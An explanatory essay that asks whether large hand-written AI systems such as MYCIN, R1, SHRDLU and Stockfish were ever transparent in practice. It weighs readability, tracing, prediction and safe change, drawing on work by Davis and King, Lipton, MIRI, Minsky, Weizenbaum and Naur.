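# Whether large hand-written AI systems were ever transparent in practice

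## What counts as transparent in a hand-written AI system

A hand-written AI system is a program whose rules, facts and procedures people entered by hand. A trained network, by contrast, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that a computer adjusts automatically using data. Many of the best-known AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were hand-written, including expert systems, which do a specialist's task in one narrow field. Two examples are MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, and XCON, which worked out how to assemble customers' computer orders. Cyc, a very large store of common-sense facts, is another hand-written system.

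How well people understood large hand-written AI systems matters to AI safety because many early safety plans assumed that people would design artificial general intelligence (AGI) by hand. AGI means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, and the systems that now come closest to it are trained. The early plans relied on hand-written systems being transparent. If large hand-written systems were transparent, the move to training gave up that transparency, but if they were not, the plans were flawed from the start.

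*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, summarises a common view that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, that inspecting its insides allows further checks, and that logic-based systems are typically easier to inspect. The post then raises complications, one of which is that "transparent" can mean several different things.

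### How a rule-based system runs

MYCIN and XCON were both rule-based. *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey by Davis and King first published in 1977, describes the parts such systems share. A rule is an if-then statement that fires when its conditions match the current facts. A working memory holds those facts and starts afresh with each problem. In MYCIN, a fact has four items, such as (identity, organism 1, *E. coli*, 0.8), where the last item is a number from −1 to 1 that gives the strength of the evidence. The rules and the lasting facts make up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them.

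The engine compares the rules' conditions with the working memory, picks a rule that matches, and carries out that rule's action, which usually adds, changes or deletes a fact. It then repeats these steps on the updated memory until no rule matches or an action halts it.

Rules in a rule-based system don't call each other the way procedures do in an ordinary program. A rule can only leave a fact in working memory, where any other rule may match it on the next cycle. Davis and King trace both a strength and a weakness to this arrangement. A writer can add a rule without editing the others, since none of them refers to it. But anyone who wants to work out what happens next has to keep the whole memory in mind and scan the whole rule set at every cycle.

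Several rules often match at once, and conflict resolution decides which one fires. Davis and King list five methods. The engine can pick the rule that is highest in a fixed list, the rule that matches the highest-priority facts, the most specific rule, the rule that a separate precedence network ranks first, or the rule that most recently fired or had its facts change. Real engines combine these methods. OPS5, a language for writing rule-based systems, favours rules that match the newest facts and lets each match fire only once, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Conflict Resolution*.

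The way an engine chooses among matching rules can affect a program's behavior in ways the individual rules don't show. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program of that name, also known as XCON, when it had 772 rules. R1 relied on a "special case" strategy. If one match uses all the facts of another plus others, the engine picks the match with more facts, on the assumption that its rule fits the situation better. More specific rules therefore fire before general ones, and often instead of them. Each subtask in R1 also has a rule that closes it, whose only condition is that the subtask is the current one. Read on its own, this rule would close every subtask as soon as it opened. In practice it always fires last, because every other rule for the subtask is more specific.

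### Four abilities under one word

A person who calls a hand-written system transparent may be claiming any of four abilities:

- Reading: a person can say what one rule or line means.
- Tracing: a person can reconstruct the steps that led to a given answer.
- Prediction: a person can say beforehand what the system will do on a new input.
- Change: a person can alter one part and know what else will alter.

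Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) draws related distinctions for models that learn from data. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and work through every calculation in the model in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For some simple models, for instance, one can prove that training will settle on a single solution.

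Decomposability is close to reading. Simulatability is one demanding route to prediction, since a person must do the machine's work by hand. Tracing is less demanding because it involves following only a single run after it has happened. Lipton points out that a decision tree can grow very large while the path from its root to any one answer stays short. A rule-based system can likewise be easier to trace than to simulate. Algorithmic transparency has no exact counterpart in a system that nobody trained. The closest equivalent is knowledge of the inference engine, whose procedure its designers can state exactly.

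Lipton's list does not include the ability to change a system predictably, but Davis and King had already defined a very similar property. They call a program highly modular if a person can add, delete or replace any functional unit "with no unanticipated change to other functional units".

Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton bases this argument on the limits of human attention but offers no measurement for it. The philosopher Creel reaches a compatible view by a different argument in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Creel separates knowledge of the algorithm, knowledge of how the code carries it out, and knowledge of what happened in a particular run on particular hardware and data. To know how the code works, a person must not only be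 able to read it but also understand how the code as written produces the result. Creel adds that competent programmers can write a program whose overall algorithm is opaque.

### Five rules for filling a cabinet

A small invented example, loosely modelled on R1, pulls the four abilities apart. A cabinet has a top, a middle and a bottom slot. Working memory lists the parts on the order and the free slots. When several rules match, the engine fires the one with the most conditions, and a tie goes to the rule higher on the list. There are four rules to begin with:

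- Supply rule: if a power supply has no slot yet and a bottom slot is free, put the supply in the bottom slot.
- Disk rule: if a disk drive has no slot yet and a middle slot is free, put the drive in the middle slot.
- Fan rule: if a fan has no slot yet and a top slot is free, put the fan in the top slot.
- Extra-cabinet rule: if a part has no slot yet, add an empty cabinet to the order.

An order for a supply, a disk drive and a fan fills one cabinet neatly. An order for a supply and two disk drives goes less well. The first drive takes the middle slot, no rule allows the second drive anywhere else, and the extra-cabinet rule fires. The customer pays for two cabinets while the top slot of the first stands empty. So an engineer adds a fifth rule:

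- Second-disk rule: if a disk drive has no slot yet, a top slot is free and a power supply is in place, put the drive in the top slot.

The two-drive order now fits in one cabinet, as the engineer intended. But nothing in the new rule mentions a second drive. Its conditions also match the ordinary order with one drive and a fan, and its three conditions beat the disk rule's two. This is what happens to that ordinary order before and after the addition:

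| Cycle | With four rules | With the second-disk rule added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply rule: supply to bottom | Supply rule: supply to bottom |
| 2 | Disk rule: drive to middle | Second-disk rule: drive to top |
| 3 | Fan rule: fan to top | Extra-cabinet rule: add a cabinet |
| 4 | No rule matches; stop | Fan rule: fan to top of new cabinet |
| 5 | | No rule matches; stop |

The engineer wrote a rule for orders with two drives and no fan, and orders with one drive and a fan now ship in two cabinets.

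Anyone can still say what each of the five sentences means, except for the extra-cabinet rule. Taken literally, that rule would add a cabinet at the start of every order. It works correctly only because its single condition makes it lose to every other rule that matches. Davis and King call this kind of dependence implicit context, where a rule applies only when the conditions of some earlier rules have failed, but this requirement is not in the rule's text.

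An engineer can trace this system's behavior completely. The table is a trace, and the engineer can see from it that the drive took the fan's slot in cycle 2. At this size, anyone patient enough to run the engine on paper can also predict what the system will do.

The system is hard to change safely. The engineer added a rule without editing the disk rule or the fan rule, and both still mean what they meant, but the disk rule no longer fires for this order and the fan goes somewhere else. With only five rules to check, a careful person would have caught the problem. But catching it required comparing the new rule with all the others for every kind of order, which takes more work as the rule set grows, even if the new rule is one short sentence.

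The obvious repair is to add a condition to the second-disk rule so that it fires only when another disk drive also has no slot. This fixes the one-drive order. An order for a supply, two drives and a fan needs two cabinets in any case, but the repaired rules put both drives in the first cabinet and the fan alone in the second, where it has nothing to cool.

The rules alone also do not determine the outcome. Suppose an order includes a tape drive, which only the extra-cabinet rule covers. The engine places everything else and then adds empty cabinets forever. If the engine let each match fire only once, as OPS5 does, the same rules would make it add one useless cabinet and stop without placing the tape drive.

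### How far the example carries over

Real programs of the period were also sensitive to the order of their rules. Davis and King discuss a system by Donald Waterman that adds single-digit numbers with five rules and would not add at all if the fifth rule came before the first. They also cite Allen Newell's simulations of human memory, some of which behave very differently although they differ only in the order of two rules. They judged that the overall behaviour of a rule-based system may not be at all evident from its rules, even for very simple tasks. Reading the rules shows what knowledge the system may contain better than it shows how the system works. They thought the reverse was often true of ordinary procedural code, where the behaviour is reasonably clear but the knowledge is buried in the procedures.

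In some designs, rules are less likely to interfere with each other. MYCIN works backwards from a question. It gathers the rules whose conclusions bear on that question and generally applies all of them, so one rule does not displace another as in the cabinet. Davis and King report that rule order is usually unimportant in systems of this kind, and that inserting a new rule is often simple enough to automate. A new MYCIN rule can still change the result in any case it matches, but the engineer generally doesn't have to worry that it will displace another rule. How easily people can change a rule-based system therefore depends on its engine as well as its size.

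In a shorter paper of the same year, also titled *R1*, McDermott counted 666 rules in the program, excluding those that only print the output. On average, three different rules could fire immediately after any given one. When R1 configured an order without backtracking, it fired rules about 800 times. A person could tediously follow that sequence in a log, but to predict it without running the program, they would have to work out which rule fires next about 800 times.

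Experiments with much smaller rule sets suggest where people begin to struggle. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people recruited online applied written rules about which meals or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so prior knowledge could not help them. Some questions asked them to predict the system's recommendation, while what-if questions changed one observation and asked whether the recommendation would still be right. In the experiments that varied length, with rule sets of two, five or ten lines, the what-if questions took about 14 seconds longer than the prediction questions in the meal version and 21 seconds longer in the medicine version, and people got them wrong more often. Each extra line added about a second, and length had no clear effect on accuracy.

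Those questions changed the input rather than a rule, so they test prediction on a similar case. Predicting the effect of a new rule requires the same comparison for many inputs. The test was also fairly easy, because each question needed only one pass through the rules, and no rule changed the facts that the next one used. Lage and colleagues also kept only participants who had passed practice questions, 367 of the 900 they recruited.

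Ordering the rules seems to add to the difficulty. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a small test in which students used several kinds of rule-based model to make predictions. They were least accurate with the one that chained its rules by "else-if", so that each rule applied only if none of those above it did. The paper gives the ordering as a likely reason, though the models also differed in other ways.

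A trained network is hard to read. Its weights are numbers to which nobody assigned a human meaning, and no single weight corresponds to an instruction like "put the fan in the top slot". An engineer can trace a run by recording every multiplication, but the trace shows arithmetic rather than reasons. To learn what the network will do on a new input, people usually run it. To change it, they adjust the weights, usually by more training, and a change aimed at one kind of input can alter the answers to others. Lipton added in 2018 that nobody understood how deep learning's training procedures work or could guarantee in advance that they would succeed on a new problem. A rule-based system is clearly easier to read, and also easier to trace because its logs consist of sentences. It is much easier to predict and change when it has five rules, but that advantage is much harder to see when it has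 772.

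## The case that designed code can be understood

People who expect to understand hand-written AI argue that somebody put each part there for a reason, so an inspector can look for that reason. Nobody had such a reason for the value of any one weight in a trained network. They do not usually claim that a hand-written system never surprises its programmers.

### What inspection adds to testing

Luke Muehlhauser gathered this view from work going back to 1977 in his 2013 MIRI post on transparency. The argument starts from the limits of testing. Checking a system's outputs shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried, and most systems have far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Muehlhauser quotes Nusser (2009), who reports that safety engineers distrust neural networks even when the networks are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will do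 well on every other input.

Reading a program's code can reveal behavior that testing misses, as with quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order. In its simplest form, the program takes the first item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each of those two groups the same way. It needs about 11,000 comparisons to sort a thousand items in random order. A tester could try random lists for years and conclude that the program is always fast. But someone who reads the code can work out, without running it, that a list already in order is a bad case. The first item is then always the smallest, so one of the two groups is always empty, each pass deals with only one item, and the program makes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons.

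Logic-based systems should suit this kind of inspection especially well, because people write both the knowledge and the reasoning as statements with exact meanings. Galliers (1988), quoted by Muehlhauser, argued that a theory written as logical axioms is "open to examination". A reader can check whether the axioms contradict each other, or whether they imply something their writers did not intend when they put the idea in English. Suppose one axiom gives a drug to every patient with a fever and another forbids it to anyone allergic to it. A reader can find the conflict before the system is used on a patient who has both the fever and the allergy. Exact meanings also allow people to attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.

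But Galliers did not extend this praise to programs in general. Galliers wrote that in ordinary code for problem-solving systems, properties are often implicit in the whole system, which makes it "impossible to investigate the role or effects of any individual aspect". The praise therefore excludes most hand-written software, and arguably R1 too. R1's rule for closing a subtask made sense only because the engine always fired it last, whereas an axiom means the same thing wherever it appears in a list.

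Whitby (1996), another of Muehlhauser's sources, wrote that the safety problems of knowledge-based systems and search-based problem solvers were "as nothing compared to" those of neural networks and of programs that a computer evolves by trial and error. Whitby thought that people could test a system built with these newer methods on a number of cases and know that it worked, but would not typically be able to know exactly how. This comparison could be true even if the older systems were hard to understand.

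Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) instead compared methods that all learn from data. They wrote that it may be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network made a judgment. An auditor has a better chance with a decision tree (a branching series of questions) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by probabilities). On this account, the form of the finished system matters more than who or what produced it, and a trained system can be transparent. Muehlhauser added in a note that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network.

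Some of the works in the post call for transparency but do not report that existing programs had it. Boden (1977) wanted programmers to write code whose workings a reader could see, as a way to keep people in control. Fox and Das (2000) thought that conventional software design was often ad hoc, and that AI software design was little better and possibly worse.

If the common view is right, Muehlhauser concluded, people who want safe AI should put disproportionate effort into transparent methods and into making opaque ones more transparent. But Muehlhauser was unsure that logical systems keep their advantage as they grow. A logical AI with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but the post leaves open whether that holds with 100,000 of each. A Bayesian network can at least give a probability for any of its variables, while a set of logical statements may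 imply neither a claim nor its opposite. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of rules. In the cabinet example, the engineer had to compare the new rule with only four old ones. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, and 100,000 rules form about five billion.

Muehlhauser also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the tools people use to inspect it. This matters for any comparison with trained networks, since a good tool can make a poor design look clear. He answered neither question in the post.

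### Grown and crafted

The more recent form of the argument concerns how people make AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, call today's systems "grown, not crafted", and Lawfare's review names this as one of the main sources of danger in their account. They write that engineers failed at crafting AI "but eventually succeeded in growing it", a passage Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Computers became powerful enough to produce capable systems by repeatedly making small adjustments to their weights, and no human had to understand the result.

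Researchers outside their camp describe the work similarly. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared it to gardening in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). A gardener can grow a tomato plant by planting a seed, watering it and weeding around it, and still have no idea how the plant works.

The contrast holds only if crafted software really is different. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this claim in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies the book. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. They say its engineers could have explained the exact and entire meaning of every number in the program and every number it generated as it ran. They add that the engineers could have predicted "with some confidence" how changing a number would change the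 program's behaviour, and would not have included a part without knowing what it did.

For comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares describe one of the best demonstrations they had seen of people debugging a trained network. In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, had gathered statistics on which words and sentences most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained another AI to summarise them in English. When they asked the small model which number was bigger, some of the most active positions were those that usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, and the model answered correctly.

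Yudkowsky applauded the repair, but the two authors point out that it would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. Such a program might split each number at the decimal point and compare the pieces as whole numbers, so it would treat .11 as larger than .9 because 11 is more than 9. A programmer would see the mistake on a first reading and know which line to change.

The Python program shows that people can understand five lines of code, which nobody disputes. Deep Blue is a better example because it was a serious AI system, though the page doesn't quote anyone who built it. Even if the claim about its numbers is entirely right, it is mostly about whether people could read them. An engineer can know that a number is the program's estimate of a position several moves ahead without knowing what the estimate will be. Nor could the engineers predict all of Deep Blue's moves, since anyone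 able to do that could have beaten Kasparov without it.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against mistaking one level of understanding for another. Someone who asks how a car's differential works wants an explanation in terms of gears, and an accurate explanation in terms of quantum fields would not help. They use this example to show that someone can know how a network's arithmetic works without knowing what the network is thinking. Similarly, a person may know what every line of a million-line program does and still not see what several thousand of those lines accomplish together.

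Trott observes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that people tend to assume human artefacts are ultimately comprehensible. The phrase "grown, not crafted" is persuasive partly because of that assumption. It describes well how trained networks come about, but it does not establish that anyone understands a large crafted system.

### Understanding a large program in parts

A few people built Deep Blue, but researchers who build structured models have made the more ambitious claim that programs too large for any one person can still be understandable. They made it in an online exchange with John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who had argued that logical and probabilistic models look clearer than neural networks mainly because people have given the parts helpful names.

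One reply came from Xuan (Tan Zhi Xuan), then a doctoral student at MIT working on probabilistic programming, in which people write a model of a process as a program that includes random choices. Xuan named three large models of the world that people had designed: the Unity game engine, which simulates physical scenes; Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Xuan wrote that all three were much easier to interpret than learned neural models, and more useful, "even if too complex for any single individual to understand".

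An epidemic simulator can be divided into two parts that exchange only counts of people in each state of health. One part calculates how infection spreads within each local population, from the numbers of healthy, infected and recovered people and the rate at which they meet. The other moves people between populations by air travel and commuting. An epidemiologist can therefore check the first part on a single city with no airport, and a transport specialist can check the second without knowing any theory of disease. If the simulated epidemic reaches a remote island too early, they can look at the travel figures first. Neither of them can say which city will peak third without running the program, because that depends on both parts together. The division therefore makes the program easier to read and trace, and easier to change as long as each change stays within one part, but it helps much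 less with predicting what the program will do.

All of this depends on the parts interacting little with each other. R1's rules all share one working memory, so nothing limits what passes between two groups of rules unless the programmers impose a limit, as McDermott did to some extent by dividing R1's work into subtasks. Xuan's examples are also ordinary software, the kind of code that Galliers thought obscure, so people who call designed systems understandable do not always mean the same systems.

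Xuan went further and argued that some programs stay understandable even when a computer writes them. Xuan distinguished structural interpretability, which comes from how a model's parts fit together, from naming interpretability, which comes from what people call the parts. In one system that Xuan cited, a computer describes a series of measurements by combining pieces that researchers chose beforehand. Because those pieces are meaningful to people, a researcher can use the finished description to judge whether the series probably repeats at regular intervals, follows a steady trend or changes abruptly at some point. For programs with uninformative names, Xuan hoped that language models could supply better ones.

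Proponents now often describe systems that mix hand-written and learned code. In its announcement, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2026) presents AI systems whose probabilistic source code is partly written by engineers, partly learned from data and partly generated from ordinary language. It claims that such programs, unlike neural networks, can be "modularly designed, debugged, and tested". *Constructability*, a proposal for AGI in plainly written code, depends on a similar hope.

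Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied to Xuan that the examples were too small. Byrnes readily accepted that a program for generating handwritten characters had a structure people could follow. But a model of the whole world would have to contain everything from the fact that tyres are usually black to tricks for solving mathematical problems. Byrnes thought it might be a billion times more complicated, and expected its structure to become unreadable as it grew. Byrnes agreed that such a model would in principle be easier to interpret than a deep network, but thought both might be far beyond people's ability to interpret by the time they reached AGI.

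Unity and GLEAMviz are large, but experts had divided their subjects into parts long before anyone wrote the programs. Physicists knew how to treat collisions separately from light, and epidemiologists knew how to treat infection separately from travel. Common sense has no such agreed divisions, so the success of these programs is weak evidence about a program that would need common sense. Xuan described this optimism about models that people can "understand, verify, and edit" as a minority view among alignment researchers, and did not claim that the matter was settled.

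Darmani, a researcher in program synthesis (getting computers to write programs), made a narrower defense of structured models, citing work by Osbert Bastani that approximates a neural network with a decision tree. Darmani asked whether anyone would deny that the tree was more interpretable than the original network. A critic replied that a tree large enough to approximate GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would not be very interpretable either. One could trace any single decision back through it, but could hardly predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. Darmani answered that being able to trace a decision "counts as victory", at least in comparison with neural nets, and that the same criticism would apply to any large software system.

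The critic wanted to be able to predict a system's behaviour, but Darmani was content with being able to trace it. His reply is a sound defence of decision trees, but in making it he concedes a good deal about designed code. If large software systems in general cannot be predicted without running them, then having been written by people does little to make an AI safer under a plan that depends on knowing beforehand what it will do.

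### Stockfish before its neural network

Stockfish, a free chess program whose source code anyone can read, is about the most favourable example for the view that designed code can be understood. It has a single, well-understood task, its developers worked in public, and until 2020 it judged chess positions with formulas that people had written.

To choose a move, Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions where the search stops, and picks the move with the best score if both sides play well. The hand-written evaluation that produced the scores was a sum of separate terms. Some counted the pieces. Others rewarded pieces with many squares to go to, a well-sheltered king, or a passed pawn, which is one that no enemy pawn can stop from advancing. Most terms had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended them:

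blended value = p × middlegame value + (1 − p) × endgame value

Here p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. If a passed pawn were worth 20 points in the middlegame and 60 in the endgame, then at p = 0.25 the program would count it as 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50 points.

A chess player with some knowledge of programming could read most of Stockfish's hand-written code for scoring positions. Anyone could have the program print its score for a position term by term, and see how much came from king safety and how much from the pawns. The search was harder to follow because it covered a million or more positions a second, but the program did print its predicted line of play. Stockfish supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about Deep Blue when it comes to reading the code and tracing a single score.

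The evidence gives less support to the claim that engineers could predict the effect of changing a number. From 2013 the Stockfish developers used Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, to find out whether a proposed change helped. The altered program played the unaltered one, usually for thousands of games. As results came in, Fishtest calculated how probable they would be if the change brought a small, preset improvement and how probable they would be if it brought none, then took the logarithm of the ratio. A change passed if this figure reached 2.94 and failed if it reached −2.94. The limit is ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the chance of passing a change that brings no improvement, or failing one that brings the preset improvement, near 5 per cent. An improvement of 5 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, raises the expected score against an equal opponent only from 50 to 50.7 per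 cent, so a test could take tens of thousands of games.

Stockfish grew steadily stronger this way and won several championships for chess programs. Yet most of the proposed changes failed, although developers usually had a sensible chess reason for proposing them. Predicting whether a change will help is a hard test of understanding, because a developer may know exactly which positions a new term will affect without knowing whether the effect is worth seven extra points in a thousand games. Still, the developers could not reliably tell a good change from a bad one by thinking about it, even in code they had written themselves.

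Passing the test did not show why a change had worked, either. Suppose a developer raises the bonus for a rook on an open file, a column with no pawns on it, and the program wins more games. The old bonus may have been too low, or the larger one may happen to cancel an error in another term that overvalued bishops. The test gives the same result in both cases. The developers also accepted changes that removed code if the program played about as well without it, so the evaluation could shrink as well as grow. Some of the deleted terms had presumably helped once and later become redundant, which means that a term's contribution depended on the other terms.

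Stockfish's developers let an automatic procedure adjust many of the program's numerical values by playing many games and moving each value in whichever direction scored better. People decided that there should be a term for king safety and what it should measure, but its weight came partly from this procedure, which is much like training. Whitby's description of neural networks, as systems that people can test and know to work without knowing exactly how, fits this part of Stockfish fairly well.

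In September 2020 the developers released a much stronger version that used a small neural network to evaluate most positions. They later deleted the hand-written evaluation, along with its printed breakdown into king safety, pawns and the other terms.

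## The case that large programs outgrow their authors

Stockfish's developers could not reliably predict whether a change would help, but they generally knew what each part of the program was for. In the 1960s and 1970s, several well-known AI researchers suspected that people who wrote larger programs by hand were losing even that knowledge.

### Programs that grow by patches

In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967), Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, described the problem while arguing against the belief that people can program a computer to do something only if they know exactly how to do it. He thought that programmers must be exact about a language's grammar but can be vague about what the program will do.

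Minsky's simplest example is an eight-line program for finding square roots. It starts with a guess of 1, divides the number by the guess, and averages the result with the guess to get the next guess. It repeats this until the square of the guess is within 0.001 of the number. For 9, the guesses are 1, 5, 3.4, 3.024 and 3.0001. Each line is clear, but a reader needs some mathematics to see that the guesses will always close in on the root. Until someone does that analysis, Minsky wrote, the program expresses "a useful but poorly understood idea". In the revised version of the essay, the program's last line mistakenly prints the remaining error instead of the root, so its answer for 9 would be about −0.0005.

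Minsky argued that larger programs stop resembling a sequence of steps. He discussed a question-answering program that Bertram Raphael wrote at MIT in 1964. The program used what people had already told it to determine whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". If people had told it that a chain was part of a bicycle, but not that anyone owned a chain, it interpreted "Dick has a chain" to mean that the chain was part of Dick. If someone had typed "John owns a chain" first, the program had evidence for both meanings, and it correctly chose "owns" because Dick, like John, was a person. Even someone who understood this procedure completely could not tell how the program would interpret a sentence without knowing everything typed before it.

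Minsky compared a procedure in a program to a small court that weighs evidence. A large program contains many such courts, which refer cases to each other. The programmer writes the principles for these referrals but may have "only a very incomplete understanding" of when and where they will happen.

Patches make matters worse. Minsky's example comes from a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals eat the missionaries on any bank where they outnumber them. Warren Teitelman's program for such puzzles at first let missionaries get eaten. Teitelman typed in a piece of advice that made the part of the program that judged progress reject any move that left missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first. When the puzzle has as many missionaries as cannibals, this works, because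 unequal numbers on one bank mean that cannibals outnumber missionaries on one bank or the other. But that condition appears nowhere in the advice. With four missionaries and three cannibals, the program would reject a move that left two missionaries and one cannibal on the first bank, even though everyone would be safe.

Teitelman could add the advice without knowing much about how the program judged progress. This was convenient but risky because, as Minsky pointed out, an earlier patch elsewhere might keep certain moves from ever reaching that part of the program, and a missionary would still get eaten. The programmer could then work through the whole program and repair it properly, or add more advice. Programmers who keep adding advice eventually begin "to hope instead of know", because they can no longer predict what the program will do.

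Minsky thought some big programs had already outgrown their authors, though he named none. He expected this to become more common once several people could work on one program from separate terminals, until no single programmer understood the whole program. He regarded the looseness as part of what made programming powerful.

### SHRDLU

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, was among the most admired AI programs of its time. People typed to it in English about toy blocks on a screen, and it moved the blocks as they asked. According to Winograd (1973), it could answer questions about where the blocks were, what had happened earlier in the conversation and, to a limited extent, its own reasoning. He deliberately kept its subject matter very small.

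Even in this small world, the parts of the program depended on each other. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean moving a pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or moving the pyramid onto a block that is already in the box. SHRDLU checked the scene to choose between such readings, so its parse of a sentence could depend on where the blocks were. *The problem with SHRDLU*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, notes that the program's language processing was mixed in with its planning and that it was hard to draw general lessons from SHRDLU.

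In *Breaking the Complexity Barrier again* (1973), Winograd argued that programmers needed environments that gave them much more help with writing large programs. A few years later he used the example of extending a program that schedules rooms. Programmers already knew how to write each component, or something like it. The hard part was fitting the components together, especially for someone who did not know them well.

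SHRDLU's history supports both sides. Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student at MIT, recalled that Winograd had rushed to get the program ready for his thesis defence, patching the low-level code directly and never copying the changes back into the source. Anyone who later read the source was reading a slightly different program from the one that ran. But McDonald and three others then rewrote much of SHRDLU, and he remembered their version as utterly robust. People other than the author could evidently master a program of that size, at least while the author was around to ask.

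### Programs without a theory behind them

Minsky's colleague Joseph Weizenbaum drew a much darker conclusion in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He described the huge programs on which governments and armed forces relied, including systems for selecting targets in Vietnam. Teams built these programs over many years from whatever techniques worked. By the time the programs came into use, most of the team had left or moved on to other work, and no single person or small group could understand how the programs worked.

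Weizenbaum saw two consequences. Officials would act on criteria that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody would be able to change the programs much, because any substantial change made without understanding them in detail would probably stop them from working at all. He thought the operating systems of some large computers had already reached this point. Nobody liked these systems, but they couldn't be scrapped because too many people depended on them.

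He did not blame size alone. Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mathlab, a program for algebra and calculus, both rested on explicit theories. Unless the program had a bug, someone who rejected one of Mathlab's answers was disagreeing with the mathematics rather than with a programmer.

In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Weizenbaum's student Rosenberg (1980) looked more closely at this exception. MACSYMA was a very large program for calculus, but its users could check its answers without reading its code. If it gave x³ as the integral of 3x², they could differentiate x³ and get 3x² back. This kind of check could show that an answer was wrong but not which lines of code to change, and Rosenberg thought the code of such a system might itself be largely incomprehensible.

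Bank of America had no such theory to check its programs against. When designers began to computerise the bank in the late 1960s, they found no complete set of rules for banking. Staff had dealt with unusual transactions informally, case by case. The designers had to write rules, which changed how the bank made decisions. A hand-written program for common sense would have much the same problem, since nobody has a theory of common sense like the theory of calculus.

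Rosenberg also explained that programmers keep patching even when nobody is hurrying them because tracking down a bug is interesting, while reorganising the program afterwards is tedious. But Rosenberg's evidence that incomprehensible systems were common was fairly informal. Most of the computer scientists Rosenberg spoke to could name a favourite example, often an operating system.

Weizenbaum returned to the subject in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Bruce Buchanan disliked much of the book, but in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he accepted that programs are not easily understood and called this "a great shortcoming". The admission was significant because he had worked on Dendral and was helping to develop MYCIN. He proposed writing programs that could show their line of reasoning and answer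 questions about their assumptions. This kind of tracing would help a doctor judge one answer more than it would help an engineer alter the program.

### Naur on what the text leaves out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up as they work. In his view, the code and its documentation are secondary and cannot hold all of that understanding. A program could therefore become incomprehensible even if its authors had understood it very well.

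He began with a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, extensive notes on the design, and a contract for personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The existing structure already provided for what the second group needed, and the documentation discussed this at length. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

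Naur's other case was a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since its design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Other groups, who ran the program at particular sites, had documentation and full guidance but regularly got into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

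Naur used an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to describe what the experienced programmers had. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other situations that resemble them. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture this kind of resemblance, just as none could capture the resemblance between two faces.

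Programmers with a theory of their program can therefore do what the documents alone do not allow. They can say which part of the world each piece of the program deals with, explain why each piece is the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Suppose a shop's billing program has to handle euros as well as dollars. A programmer could treat the currency like the customer's language, as a label to print on the bill, or like a tax rate, as a number that may change. Both versions might print correct bills on the first day, but the label version will cause trouble as soon as the exchange rate moves. Naur argued that a change can usually be made in several ways that work, and that only someone with the theory can tell which one fits the program.

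Naur held that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and people notice the death only when they need to change it. A new programmer can keep the theory alive by working alongside people who have it. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from the documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

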